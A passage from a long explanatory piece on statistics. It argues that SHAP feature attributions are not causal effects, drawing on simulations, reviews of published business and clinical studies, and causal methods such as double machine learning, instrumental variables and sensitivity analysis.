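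Bug reports have the same hidden cause, the customer's need. Running into a bug lowers the odds of renewal by just under 2%, and reporting it has no effect on renewal. But customers with a need of 1 report about 73% of the bugs they run into, compared with 27% for customers with a need of −1. Customers with greater need also use the product more, so they run into more bugs.

Usage and recent upgrades fully explain the link between advertising and renewal, and the model includes both, so advertising has no hidden confounder. The model still credits advertising because its regularization penalty favors a single variable that summarizes two causes of renewal.

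In the simulation, each sales call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27. The call itself contributes 0.035, the interaction it adds contributes 0.105, and a greater need for the product contributes about 0.13. The number of interactions is therefore a mediator, and its correlation with sales calls is 0.94. Dillon and colleagues report that most of the credit for the effect of sales calls went to interactions. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, the credit given to sales calls came closer to their true effect. This works because nothing else in the simulation affects how many calls a customer gets.

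Reading attributions as causal effects worked for the economy. Going from the worst economy to the best doubles the odds of renewal, and the credits reflect this fairly well. Analysts can use the data to show that the economy is independent of the other recorded features, but they need knowledge of the business to rule out a hidden confounder.

In the global ranking, the three features with the most credit are discounts, advertising and bug reports. Two of them have no causal effect, and the third has a small effect in the opposite direction from its credit. A finance department can still use the model to forecast revenue, because customers who report more bugs really do renew more often. But the same chart can mislead a team that uses it to decide what the company should change.

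### Errors in decisions

A team that read these credits as effects could make several kinds of mistake:

- It could spend money on a proxy. A larger advertising budget would bring no extra renewals.
- It could move a variable the wrong way. Smaller discounts would lose a few customers, although the chart suggests they would help.
- It could neglect something that works. Sales calls look weaker than they are because interactions hold much of their credit.
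- It could expect too much from something that works. In the running example, the model 2X1 + X2 gives X1 twice its true effect.

These mistakes can compound when money is limited. Suppose an education authority has $3,000 to spend per child and uses the model 2X1 + X2 to predict earnings. One unit of X1 (schooling) costs $3,000, and one unit of X2 (books at home) costs $1,000. The model predicts that earnings would rise by 2 if the authority spent the $3,000 on schooling and by 3 if it spent the money on books, so the authority buys books. Earnings don't change, whereas schooling would have raised them by 1.

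People can catch some of these errors with common sense, since nobody would add bugs to a product to keep its customers. But Dillon and colleagues point out that the idea that advertising increases renewals seems plausible, so a company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

A plausible explanation can also make people trust a model too quickly. Kumar and colleagues cite Passi and Jackson's ethnographic study of a corporate data science team. In one case, project managers judged a model useful as soon as they saw its list of important features. When some features looked odd, a data scientist told them that models don't approach data as people do. If people accept the features they expected and explain away the surprising ones, the list can hardly give them a reason to doubt the model.

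A credit can mislead readers even about the model itself. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its credit. For the person in the running example, X2 has a credit of 2 in the model 2X1 + X2, but raising X2 by one unit raises the prediction by only 1, because the credit measures the distance from the average rather than the effect of a further change.

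The gap between a feature's credit and the effect of changing it can be wider in nonlinear models. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the models x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2x2x3 at the point where all three features equal 1. If the features are independent with mean 0, each feature's marginal credit is 1 in both models, but raising x2 by one unit adds 1 to the first prediction and 2 to the second.

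Their other example is an admissions rule that depends only on gender and department. The rule rejects a woman who applies to one of the two departments but would admit a man who applied there, yet her gender gets a credit of exactly 0. Her gender raises the score when considered alone and lowers it by the same amount when combined with her department, so the two effects cancel in the Shapley average.

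*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who plots the credit for age against age for many patients. The plot can look stable but misstate how the prediction changes with age, because the credits of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age. The plot is accurate if the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes separately to the prediction.

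### A review of 181 business studies

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) examines how business researchers interpret explanations. The March 2026 version covers 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, another explanation method, and 94% of them used SHAP. Of the 181 papers, 97.8% interpreted the strength of features and 75.4% interpreted their direction.

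Attributions are a reasonable way to describe a model. The problem arises when a paper moves from claims about the prediction to claims about the outcome, for instance from "raises the predicted probability of churn" to "raises churn". Wang and colleagues found that 42.5% of the 181 papers they reviewed read explanations as facts about the data in this way. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. One study they cite used SHAP values to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, then based advice to managers on the results.

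The 42.5% includes both papers that made causal claims and papers that only called a feature "associated with" the outcome without limiting the explanation to the model. An association is a weaker claim than a causal effect, but it can also be wrong. In the earlier diabetes example, a large breakfast gets negative credit even though breakfast size is unrelated to the disease.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers stopped their main search once they had 150 suitable papers, so the sample isn't random. They compared their own labels with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and rechecked the papers where the two disagreed. According to the appendix, the label "misuse" required a severity score of 4, but the printed scale stops at 3.

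### Eighty-one simulated data sets

Wang and colleagues tested how often such readings are right. They simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, with 10, 20 or 30 features and a yes-or-no outcome. The data sets also differed in the correlation between one pair of features and in the numbers of squared terms and interactions. They tried many kinds of model on each data set and explained the most accurate one with SHAP and LIME.

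Their first measure, direction alignment, asks whether the credit moves the same way as the outcome. Take a case x and change only feature j by an amount δ, between one and three standard deviations up or down. If G is the true equation for the outcome, the explanation passes when

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\phi_j(x+\delta)-\phi_j(x)\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(G(x+\delta)-G(x)\big).$$

When the true change is negligible, the credit must also barely change. The score is the proportion of cases and changes that pass. The model 2X1 + X2 in the running example would score 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

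The second measure, strength alignment, compares two rankings of the features by average absolute credit. One ranking comes from the fitted model and the other from applying SHAP to the true equation. The score is the rank correlation between them,

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j D_j^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where Dj is the difference between feature j's two ranks and d is the number of features. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones.

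Average scores for strength alignment and direction alignment were high, and SHAP generally did better than LIME, but some data sets had much lower scores. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which for direction is little better than guessing.

In the running example, swapping Z and X1 in the ranking lowers the strength score to 0.5. The true equation ranks Z first, X1 second and X2 last, while the ridge model with λ = 1 ranks X1 first and Z second. With 10 or more features, the rankings would have to differ far more to produce the same score.

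More accurate models had better explanations, though high accuracy did not guarantee a good one. Among models with test accuracies between 70% and 90%, SHAP's direction alignment rose by 0.104 for every 5 percentage points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues name correlation between features as the main data property that lowered alignment, though squared terms and interactions also lowered it.

Each data set had only one pair of correlated features, so the problem may well be worse in real data, where many features are usually correlated. On the other hand, the pair had a correlation of exactly 1 in a third of the data sets, and no method could separate the effects of two identical columns.

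These tests check direction and ranking, not whether SHAP can identify causal effects. The models had access to every feature in the true equation, so there was no hidden confounder. The direction test also holds the other features fixed, so it ignores any effect that passes through a mediator. The high average scores are therefore no reason to trust SHAP in a case like the discounts in the subscriber simulation, where the credit has the wrong sign because a confounder is missing.

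### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models can predict equally well while relying on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. For each data set, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and ranked the features with SHAP. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks were about 10% of the list apart, or two places in a list of 20. Some features moved much further. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh in another.

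They suggest using this disagreement as a warning sign. The more closely the ten SHAP rankings agreed, the better they matched the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 across data sets. Agreement among the rankings had a correlation of only 0.33 with direction alignment. Checking whether the models make the same predictions is less useful for judging a ranking, since agreement in predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with strength alignment.

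However, agreement between models can't reveal a missing confounder. With plenty of data and no record of Z, every accurate model in the running example will be close to 2X1 + X2, so all of them will give nearly the same wrong credits.

Averaging the explanations of several models is not a dependable remedy either. According to the paper's main text, averaging over the ten models improved SHAP's direction alignment, but according to the appendix, it made alignment significantly worse.

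### Clinical prediction papers

Medical papers that use SHAP often warn against reading its values as causal effects. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted live births after fertility treatment using data from 7,773 egg retrievals. In a section titled "Interpretability versus causality", they explain that SHAP values "quantify statistical association within the model, not causal effects", and that a high SHAP value for age or embryo quality doesn't show that changing either would change the chance of a live birth.

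Elsewhere in the same discussion, they write that "maternal age exerted a greater impact on patient-specific outcome variability" than embryo quality. They base this claim about births on a ranking of credits, in which age has the highest average absolute credit, 0.494, compared with 0.451 for embryo quality. The paper notes that younger women more often produce better embryos, so embryo quality is probably a mediator. If so, the credit for age may leave out much of its total effect, as with sales calls and interactions.

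The gap between warning and interpretation is wider in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries among 4,465 people aged 35 to 45. The researchers call their SHAP rankings "model-attribution results rather than causal effects" and repeat the point several times. They then spend several paragraphs on biological mechanisms, presented as hypotheses, that might explain why each feature matters.

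In Li and colleagues' model, pulse ranks fourth of 13 features, although its median in the training data was 79 beats per minute in people with calcium deposits and 80 in people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A feature with credit but no clear association of its own may be a suppressor, or it may have a real effect that confounding hides. SHAP values can't distinguish these possibilities, so the paper's biological explanation, that pulse may reflect the stiffness of blood vessels or the state of the nervous system, is premature.

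Some papers warn against reading SHAP values as causal effects, then carry out an analysis that invites that reading. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* explains that SHAP values describe associations with the model's output "rather than biological causation". It then simulates changes to the model's inputs to find "modifiable factors", including diet, sleep and exercise. The simulation shows how the model's estimate would change, just as raising X2 changes the prediction of 2X1 + X2. The data are also cross-sectional, so some people with diabetes may already have changed their diet because of the disease.

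*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, has the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis" in its methods section, but the text below it says that SHAP "does not infer causality". *SHAP-interpretable machine learning integrating exposures and multi-omics reveals immune alterations and biomarkers* also uses causal wording when it evaluates the "driving effects" of pollution, smoking and other exposures on patterns of lung disease across regions. Regions also differ in wealth, health care and many other ways, and SHAP values can't separate those differences from the effects of the exposures.

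Published SHAP results can also depend on which variables the model left out. ShangGuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) questioned a study that used dietary antioxidants to predict whether people had both cardiovascular disease and cancer, in *Comments on “Machine learning and SHAP value interpretation…”*. They noticed that baseline features received no significant credit, repeated the analysis, and concluded that the original model might have omitted those features. If it did, the antioxidants may have received credit that belonged to the missing features.

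Specific warnings are more useful than general ones. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, notes that influential features may be markers of disease severity or treatment complexity. Severity could then confound the attributions, as product need does in the subscriber simulation, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, a study of liver abscesses, identifies pairs of features that should be interpreted together, such as diabetes and age.

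When attributions are used to advise patients, the main danger is that a feature may be a proxy for something nobody can change. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* warns that advice to change such a feature is "not only unhelpful but potentially misleading". A patient who followed the advice would make the effort without changing their risk.

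It is hard to say how often clinical papers draw causal conclusions from SHAP. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies and found that only 16 reported any explanation method, and seven of those 16 used SHAP. The review found little validation of whether the explanations were clinically meaningful and stable, but it did not count causal claims.

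A warning against reading attributions as causal may not change how people use them. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that people who see a list of features and a prediction tend to connect them with a causal story. Its experiment investigated how explanations can bring people's prior beliefs into their decisions. A doctor who already believes that a feature causes a disease could easily take a high attribution as confirmation, despite the warning.

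### Debugging and hypotheses

Shapley values are still useful for debugging, because marginal credits are well suited to showing what a model does. Suppose savings receives the largest credit in a model of earnings, even though people accumulate savings after they have earned the money. An analyst who sees this can remove the feature before anyone uses the model for forecasts. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* likewise recommends using explanations to find errors, leaked information and spurious correlations before a hospital starts using a model.

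*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations exposed spurious correlations or shortcuts that models had learned. It adds that researchers usually run these checks after training, when the model has already learned the shortcut.

Kumar and colleagues point out that data scientists debugging a model may also want to know whether adding or removing a feature would improve accuracy, which can't be read from the feature's credit. In the earlier example with 29 proxies, Z ranked first once it was in the model, but adding it reduced the average squared error by only 0.3.

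A surprising credit can lead analysts to a confounder that the credit itself could not reveal, such as product need in the subscriber example. The analysts see that customers with larger discounts seem less likely to renew. They check their code, find nothing wrong and ask their business partners, who explain that sales staff give the largest discounts to customers with little interest in the product.

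Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions. In a study of semiconductor manufacturing, Senoner and colleagues used SHAP to look for links between production settings and quality, then tested the resulting hypotheses in actual production.

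The guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a high SHAP value "could signal an unmeasured proxy, not a direct cause". The subscription company could expose this kind of error by running experiments on the two features with the most credit, which would show that advertising has no effect and that discounts help slightly.

Tests can't correct the opposite error, missing a real effect, if analysts use the credits to decide what to test. In the earlier case where omitting Z hides the effect of X1, they would never test X1. The subscription company could miss the value of sales calls in the same way, unless someone who knew the business suggested testing them.

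## Methods that estimate causal effects

Shapley explanations assign credit to every feature at once. An analyst deciding what to change needs to know how much changing one particular variable would change the outcome. The analyst first chooses that variable, then uses a causal graph to decide which other variables to hold fixed, and then estimates the effect.

Pearl's back-door criterion is the usual rule for deciding which variables to hold fixed. These variables must block every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the chosen variable, and they must not include anything the chosen variable affects, since mediators carry part of the total effect. In the running example, every such path from X1 or X2 passes through Z, so holding Z fixed is enough for both. No arrow enters Z, so estimating its effect requires no adjustment.

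### Adjustment by residuals

One way to hold Z fixed is to subtract from each variable the part that Z predicts. The best prediction of X1 from Z is Z itself, and subtracting it leaves e1. The best prediction of Y is 4Z, and subtracting it leaves e1 plus noise. Regressing the remainder of Y on the remainder of X1 gives a slope of 1, the true effect of X1. The remainder of X2 is e2, which is unrelated to e1 and the noise, so its slope is 0.

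| Variable to change | Held fixed | What remains of the variable | What remains of Y | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Z | e1 | e1 + noise | 1 |
| X2 | Z | e2 | e1 + noise | 0 |
| Z | Nothing | Z | 4Z + e1 + noise | 4 |

These slopes are the total effects. Each comes from its own analysis, and nothing forces them to add up to a prediction.

With least squares, the slope between the remainders equals the coefficient from a single regression that includes the controls. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) uses this result, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, to derive the omitted-variable formula. The method is therefore only as good as the choice of controls. If the analyst subtracts what X2 predicts instead of what Z predicts, the slope for X1 is 2, as in the model without Z.

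### Double machine learning

The advantage of working with residuals is that the predictions don't have to be linear. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, start from the equations

$$Y = \theta D + g(C) + U, \qquad D = m(C) + V,$$

where D is the variable to change (the treatment), C stands for the controls, and θ is the effect. The functions g and m can have any shape, and U and V are noise that the controls don't predict. One version of the method works as follows:

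1. Divide the data into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to train one model that predicts D from C and another that predicts Y from C.
3. In the part left out, subtract the predictions from the actual values of D and Y.
4. Pool the residuals from all the parts and regress those of Y on those of D. The slope is the estimate of θ.

The models can be any that predict well, such as random forests, boosted trees or neural networks. Such models need regularization, and as shown earlier, penalizing the control variables reintroduces confounding into the treatment's coefficient. Predicting both the treatment and the outcome greatly reduces this problem. The true effect of X1 is 1, and the table compares two ways to estimate it with a ridge penalty and unlimited data.

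| Ridge penalty | One regression on X1 and Z, penalizing only Z | Residuals from two ridge regressions on Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.029 | 1.0003 |

When the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the single regression's error shrinks by a factor of about 8, and the residual method's by a factor of more than 80. The residual method improves faster because its bias depends on the product of its two models' errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. With a penalty of 1, both models are poor and the residual method's estimate is still far off.

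Dividing the data into parts prevents a different bias, which comes from overfitting. A flexible model's predictions for its training cases tend to be too close to the actual outcomes. If each prediction of Y moves a tenth of the way towards that person's outcome, the residuals of Y shrink by a tenth and the estimated effect of X1 falls from 1 to 0.9. Predicting only cases left out of training avoids this. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the procedure cross-fitting, because each part of the data is used for both training and estimation. In their simulations, overfitting shifted the estimates well below the true value, and cross-fitting removed the shift.

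Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, list three assumptions needed to interpret the result as an effect:

- Unconfoundedness: among cases with the same controls, the treatment is as good as random.
- Overlap: for any values of the controls, cases with and without the treatment both occur. In the running example, X1 has to vary among people with the same Z, or its residuals would all be zero.
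- Consistency: the treatment is well defined, and treating one case doesn't affect another.

These methods also require, statistically, that the errors of both models shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. The product of the errors then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate of ordinary sampling error.

This requirement is hard to check in practice. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) reanalyze a study of whether better-paid tasks on the online labor platform MTurk find workers sooner, with the text of the task descriptions among the controls. They find that estimates from reasonable choices of learning algorithm differ enough to change the conclusion. They also stress that no estimation method can replace careful reasoning about which assumptions connect the data to the effect.

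### Advertising and discounts

Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to the data from the subscriber simulation, with the other seven features as controls, and found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (P = 0.85). A high P-value can also come from an imprecise estimate, but the true effect in the simulation is zero, despite advertising's high SHAP credit. The method works here because the data include both of advertising's confounders, usage and recent upgrades, so the unconfoundedness assumption holds.

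For discounts, whose true effect is slightly positive, the same procedure estimated a large negative effect because the data don't include product need. Usage and bug reports capture some of that need, but much of the variation in discounts that the model doesn't predict still reflects it. Nothing in the output distinguishes this failure from the success with advertising. The standard error measures only sampling uncertainty, so more data would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

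Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst without a causal graph could look for controls among the features that carry much the same information as the treatment. For advertising, this method picks out usage and the last upgrade. For sales calls, it would pick out interactions, which is a mediator. The overlap can therefore suggest candidate controls, but it can't show whether they are confounders or mediators.

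They also advise controlling for a variable when in doubt, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split up a real effect, while a missing one tends to make a nonexistent effect appear. This is reasonable when the variable is either a confounder or a mediator, but it is bad advice for a common effect, such as the glucose reading in the diabetes example.

### Experiments and partial randomization

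If nobody has measured the confounder, the most reliable remedy is to randomize the treatment. If an experiment assigns X1 by lottery, Z no longer affects X1, so a regression of Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1, even if nobody has recorded Z.

Randomizing one feature doesn't correct the credit given to the others. With X1 randomized and Z missing, least squares gives the model X1 + 1.5X2. The coefficient of X1 is correct, but the coefficient of X2 has risen from 1 to 1.5 because X2 is now the only source of information about Z.

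Companies often can't assign a treatment directly. Bach and colleagues describe how the travel company Booking.com wanted to know whether customers who add a product such as a taxi transfer book more accommodation later. Making customers take products they don't want would be costly and unethical.

Dillon and colleagues describe several ways to estimate causal effects from partial randomness. A company can send a random group of customers an email that encourages them to try a feature. If it introduces a treatment to different groups at different times, it can compare how their outcomes change (difference-in-differences). If it gives a treatment only to customers above a cut-off, such as revenue of $5,000 a month, it can compare those just above with those just below (regression discontinuity).

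The random email is an instrumental variable. An instrument must affect the treatment, be unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. In the running example, suppose part of e1 comes from a recorded variable Q, such as how close a person grew up to a college, and X1 rises by one unit per unit of Q. Since Q is unrelated to Z, Y also rises by one unit per unit of Q. Dividing the rise in Y by the rise in X1 gives the correct effect, 1, without measuring Z.

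The economist David Card used nearness to a college as an instrumental variable for education. *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2021) reports that this method gives an estimated return to schooling of 13.2%, assuming that, given the controls, living near a college affects earnings only through education.

Small violations can cause large errors when the instrument is weak. If Q also raised Y directly by 0.1 per unit, the estimate in the example would be 1.1 instead of 1. If Q raised X1 by only 0.1 per unit, the same direct effect would make the estimate 2.

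### Instruments in feature attribution

Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, use instruments to correct the model before explaining it. They first train a model that predicts the confounded feature from the instrument and the other features. They then train a model of the outcome, replacing the feature's actual values with values drawn from those predictions. The drawn values vary with the instrument but not with the hidden confounder. They apply SHAP to this second model and call the result IV-SHAP.

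Their introductory example has the same structure as the schooling example. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1, education is ability plus another uniform variable, working time is also uniform, and income is education times working time, plus ability. For a person with an education of 1.5 and a working time of 1, the conditional credit of education should be 0.375, but a model that omits ability gives it 0.625. (The printed values are both 0.25 higher, because of a slip in one of the averages.)

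IV-SHAP was tested on data about 758 young workers in the United States, with the mother's years of education as the instrument. Two test scores, IQ and knowledge of the world of work, measured ability. The average credit given to education for earnings was computed without these scores and compared with the result from a model that included them. The relative error was 0.55 to 0.57 for ordinary SHAP and 0.15 to 0.18 for IV-SHAP.

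The improvement is large, but the benchmark is also a SHAP explanation, of a model with imperfect measures of ability. The instrument is doubtful too, because a mother's education may affect her child's earnings through family income or connections, and not only through schooling. In a second data set, which had no benchmark, the average credit for one more year of education fell only from 0.0218 to 0.0206 of earnings with quarter of birth as the instrument.

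The method also assumes that the hidden confounder doesn't affect the other features. The running example violates this assumption because Z affects X2. With Q as the instrument for X1, the corrected model is X1 + 1.5X2, the same as after an experiment on X1. Our person then gets a credit of 1 for X1, which is correct, and 3 for X2, even though X2 has no effect. To correct both credits, the analyst would also need a valid instrument for X2.

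### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Without an experiment or an instrument, an analyst can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Cinelli and Hazlett rewrite the omitted-variable formula for this purpose, using two shares of variance. One, $R^2_D$, is the share of the treatment's variance that the confounder explains, out of what the measured controls leave unexplained. The other, $R^2_Y$, is the corresponding share for the outcome, after both the controls and the treatment. The size of the bias is

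$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_D}{1-R^2_D}}\;\times\;\frac{\text{sd}(Y \text{ given the treatment and controls})}{\text{sd}(\text{treatment given the controls})},$$

where sd is the standard deviation of what remains. The data supply the second factor, and the analyst has to judge the two shares.

The analyst who has only X1 and X2 estimates the effect of X1 as 2. If the noise in Y has variance 1, the variance left in Y after adjusting for X1 and X2 is 4. The variance left in X1 after adjusting for X2 is 1.5. The second factor is the ratio of the two residual standard deviations, √4/√1.5, or about 1.63.

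We can check the formula because we know Z. Adding Z would explain 3 of the 4 units of variance left in Y and 0.5 of the 1.5 units left in X1, so the shares are 0.75 and 1/3. The square root is 0.61, and the bias is 0.61 × 1.63 = 1, which is exactly the excess in the estimate.

The analyst, who doesn't know Z, can work backwards. Cinelli and Hazlett define the robustness value as the share that a confounder would have to explain of both the treatment and the outcome to bring the estimate to zero:

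$$RV = \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\Big), \qquad f^2 = \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

Here R² is the share of the outcome's remaining variance, after accounting for the controls, that the treatment explains. X1 explains 6 of the 10 units of variance in Y that X2 leaves unexplained, so f² is 1.5 and the robustness value is 0.69. A confounder that explains less than 69% of the remaining variance in X1 and less than 69% of that in Y can't eliminate the estimated effect.

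Z accounts for half of the estimated effect. A high robustness value supports the claim that an effect exists, but does not show that the estimate is the right size.

For X2, the estimate is 1 and the robustness value is 0.45. Z explains a third of the remaining variance in X2, which is less than 45%, but it still reduces the estimate to zero because it explains 75% of the remaining variance in Y. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) makes the general point that if a confounder explains less than the robustness value for either the treatment or the outcome, it must explain more than that value for the other to eliminate the estimate.

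Knowledge of the subject can narrow the range. Suppose the analyst can argue that no hidden variable explains more than a third of the remaining variance in X1. Even a confounder that explained all the remaining variance in Y would then cause a bias of at most 1.15, so the effect of X1 must lie between 0.85 and 3.15. This range is wide, but it contains the true effect and excludes zero.

Such arguments are hard to make in absolute terms, so analysts often compare the hidden confounder with a measured one. Bach and colleagues did this with simulated data based on the Booking.com question. Their double machine learning estimate was 0.123 more bookings per customer for each additional product (confidence interval 0.107 to 0.139). This was higher than the simulation's true effect of 0.070 because customer loyalty was only partly measured.

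The robustness value was 5.4%. If the unmeasured part of loyalty were as strong a confounder as the variables describing customers' membership, the estimate would fall to as little as 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling error. The analysis correctly found that the effect is positive, but even the lowest of these figures was slightly above the true effect. In the company's own data, which the paper doesn't report in detail, the lower bound became negative when the unmeasured confounder was assumed to be as strong as all the measures of loyalty together. The analysts judged confounding that strong to be implausible.

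*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists using such subject knowledge as an open problem in sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis is also less common than it could be, given that the robustness value requires only a coefficient's t-value and the degrees of freedom. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that made causal claims without a randomized experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

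### Dividing the confounding itself

An analyst may also want to know which of the measured variables cause the confounding, for example to decide what the next study should record. This is the purpose of ConfoundingSHAP, which Brockschmidt and colleagues published in May 2026. For a treatment A that is either given (1) or not (0), the bias that remains with a set S of measured covariates held fixed is

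$$b_S(x_S) = \big(E[Y\mid A=1,x_S]-E[Y\mid A=0,x_S]\big) - E[\tau(X)\mid x_S],$$

where τ(X) is the treatment effect estimated with all the covariates held fixed. The expression in the large parentheses is the difference between treated and untreated people who are alike in S. The value function is the average bias with its sign reversed:

$$v(S) = -E\big[b_S(X_S)\big].$$

The bias is zero by definition when S contains all the covariates, so the credits add up to the bias of the raw comparison. That bias is the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people minus the average treatment effect.

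shapiq's *Confounding SHAP*, an example in the documentation of a software package, applies the method to 200 simulated cases. Treated people had outcomes 1.287 higher on average, and the estimated effect was 0.487, leaving a bias of 0.80 to divide:

| Covariate | Credit |
|---|---|
| Affects both treatment and outcome (the confounder) | 1.11 |
| Affects only the treatment | 0.11 |
| Affects only the outcome | −0.21 |
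| Changes the size of the effect | −0.21 |

The confounder clearly stands out, but the total bias of 0.80 is less trustworthy. The true average effect is about 1 by the equations Brockschmidt and colleagues give for this design, so the raw comparison is off by only roughly 0.3. Most of the "bias" in this small sample comes from underestimating the effect.

In larger tests by Brockschmidt and colleagues, the five true confounders took the top five ranks across ten repetitions with 5,000 cases and 17 covariates. The simulated covariates were independent of one another, so the tests included no proxies like X2, which gets 0.25 of the 1.5 units of bias in the running example.

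Another test used realistic correlations, taken from 1,054 patients in a trial of HIV drugs. When the treatment and outcome were replaced with simulated ones that depended on five of the 11 covariates, those five received the most credit. With the trial's actual treatment, all the credits were close to zero, as they should be when treatment is randomized. In an observational study of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart, a score for the severity of illness was among the main confounders. A meaningless patient number, added as a check, received almost no credit.

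Ordinary SHAP values can miss confounders even when applied to estimated treatment effects. In another simulation, one covariate strongly influenced both who received the treatment and the outcome, but the size of the treatment's effect depended on a different covariate. SHAP values of the estimated effects mostly credited the covariate that changed the effect, while ConfoundingSHAP mostly credited the confounder.

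Biases from different covariates can cancel. Brockschmidt and colleagues construct a case with two yes-or-no covariates and a treatment that has no effect. The raw comparison correctly shows no difference, and so does the comparison with both covariates held fixed. Holding only one fixed creates an average bias of 0.10 or 0.33, depending on which one. The resulting credits are 0.12 and −0.12, so both confounders can be detected from their credits but not from the raw comparison. But a single covariate's contributions can also cancel across different sets of covariates, which gives a real confounder a credit of zero.

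The method still can't detect a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose that Z was not recorded in the running example and X1 is the treatment. Holding X2 fixed lowers the slope of X1 from 2.5 to 2, so the method calculates a total bias of 0.5 and assigns all of it to X2. The actual bias is 1.5, because the method's reference estimate of 2 is itself too high by 1.
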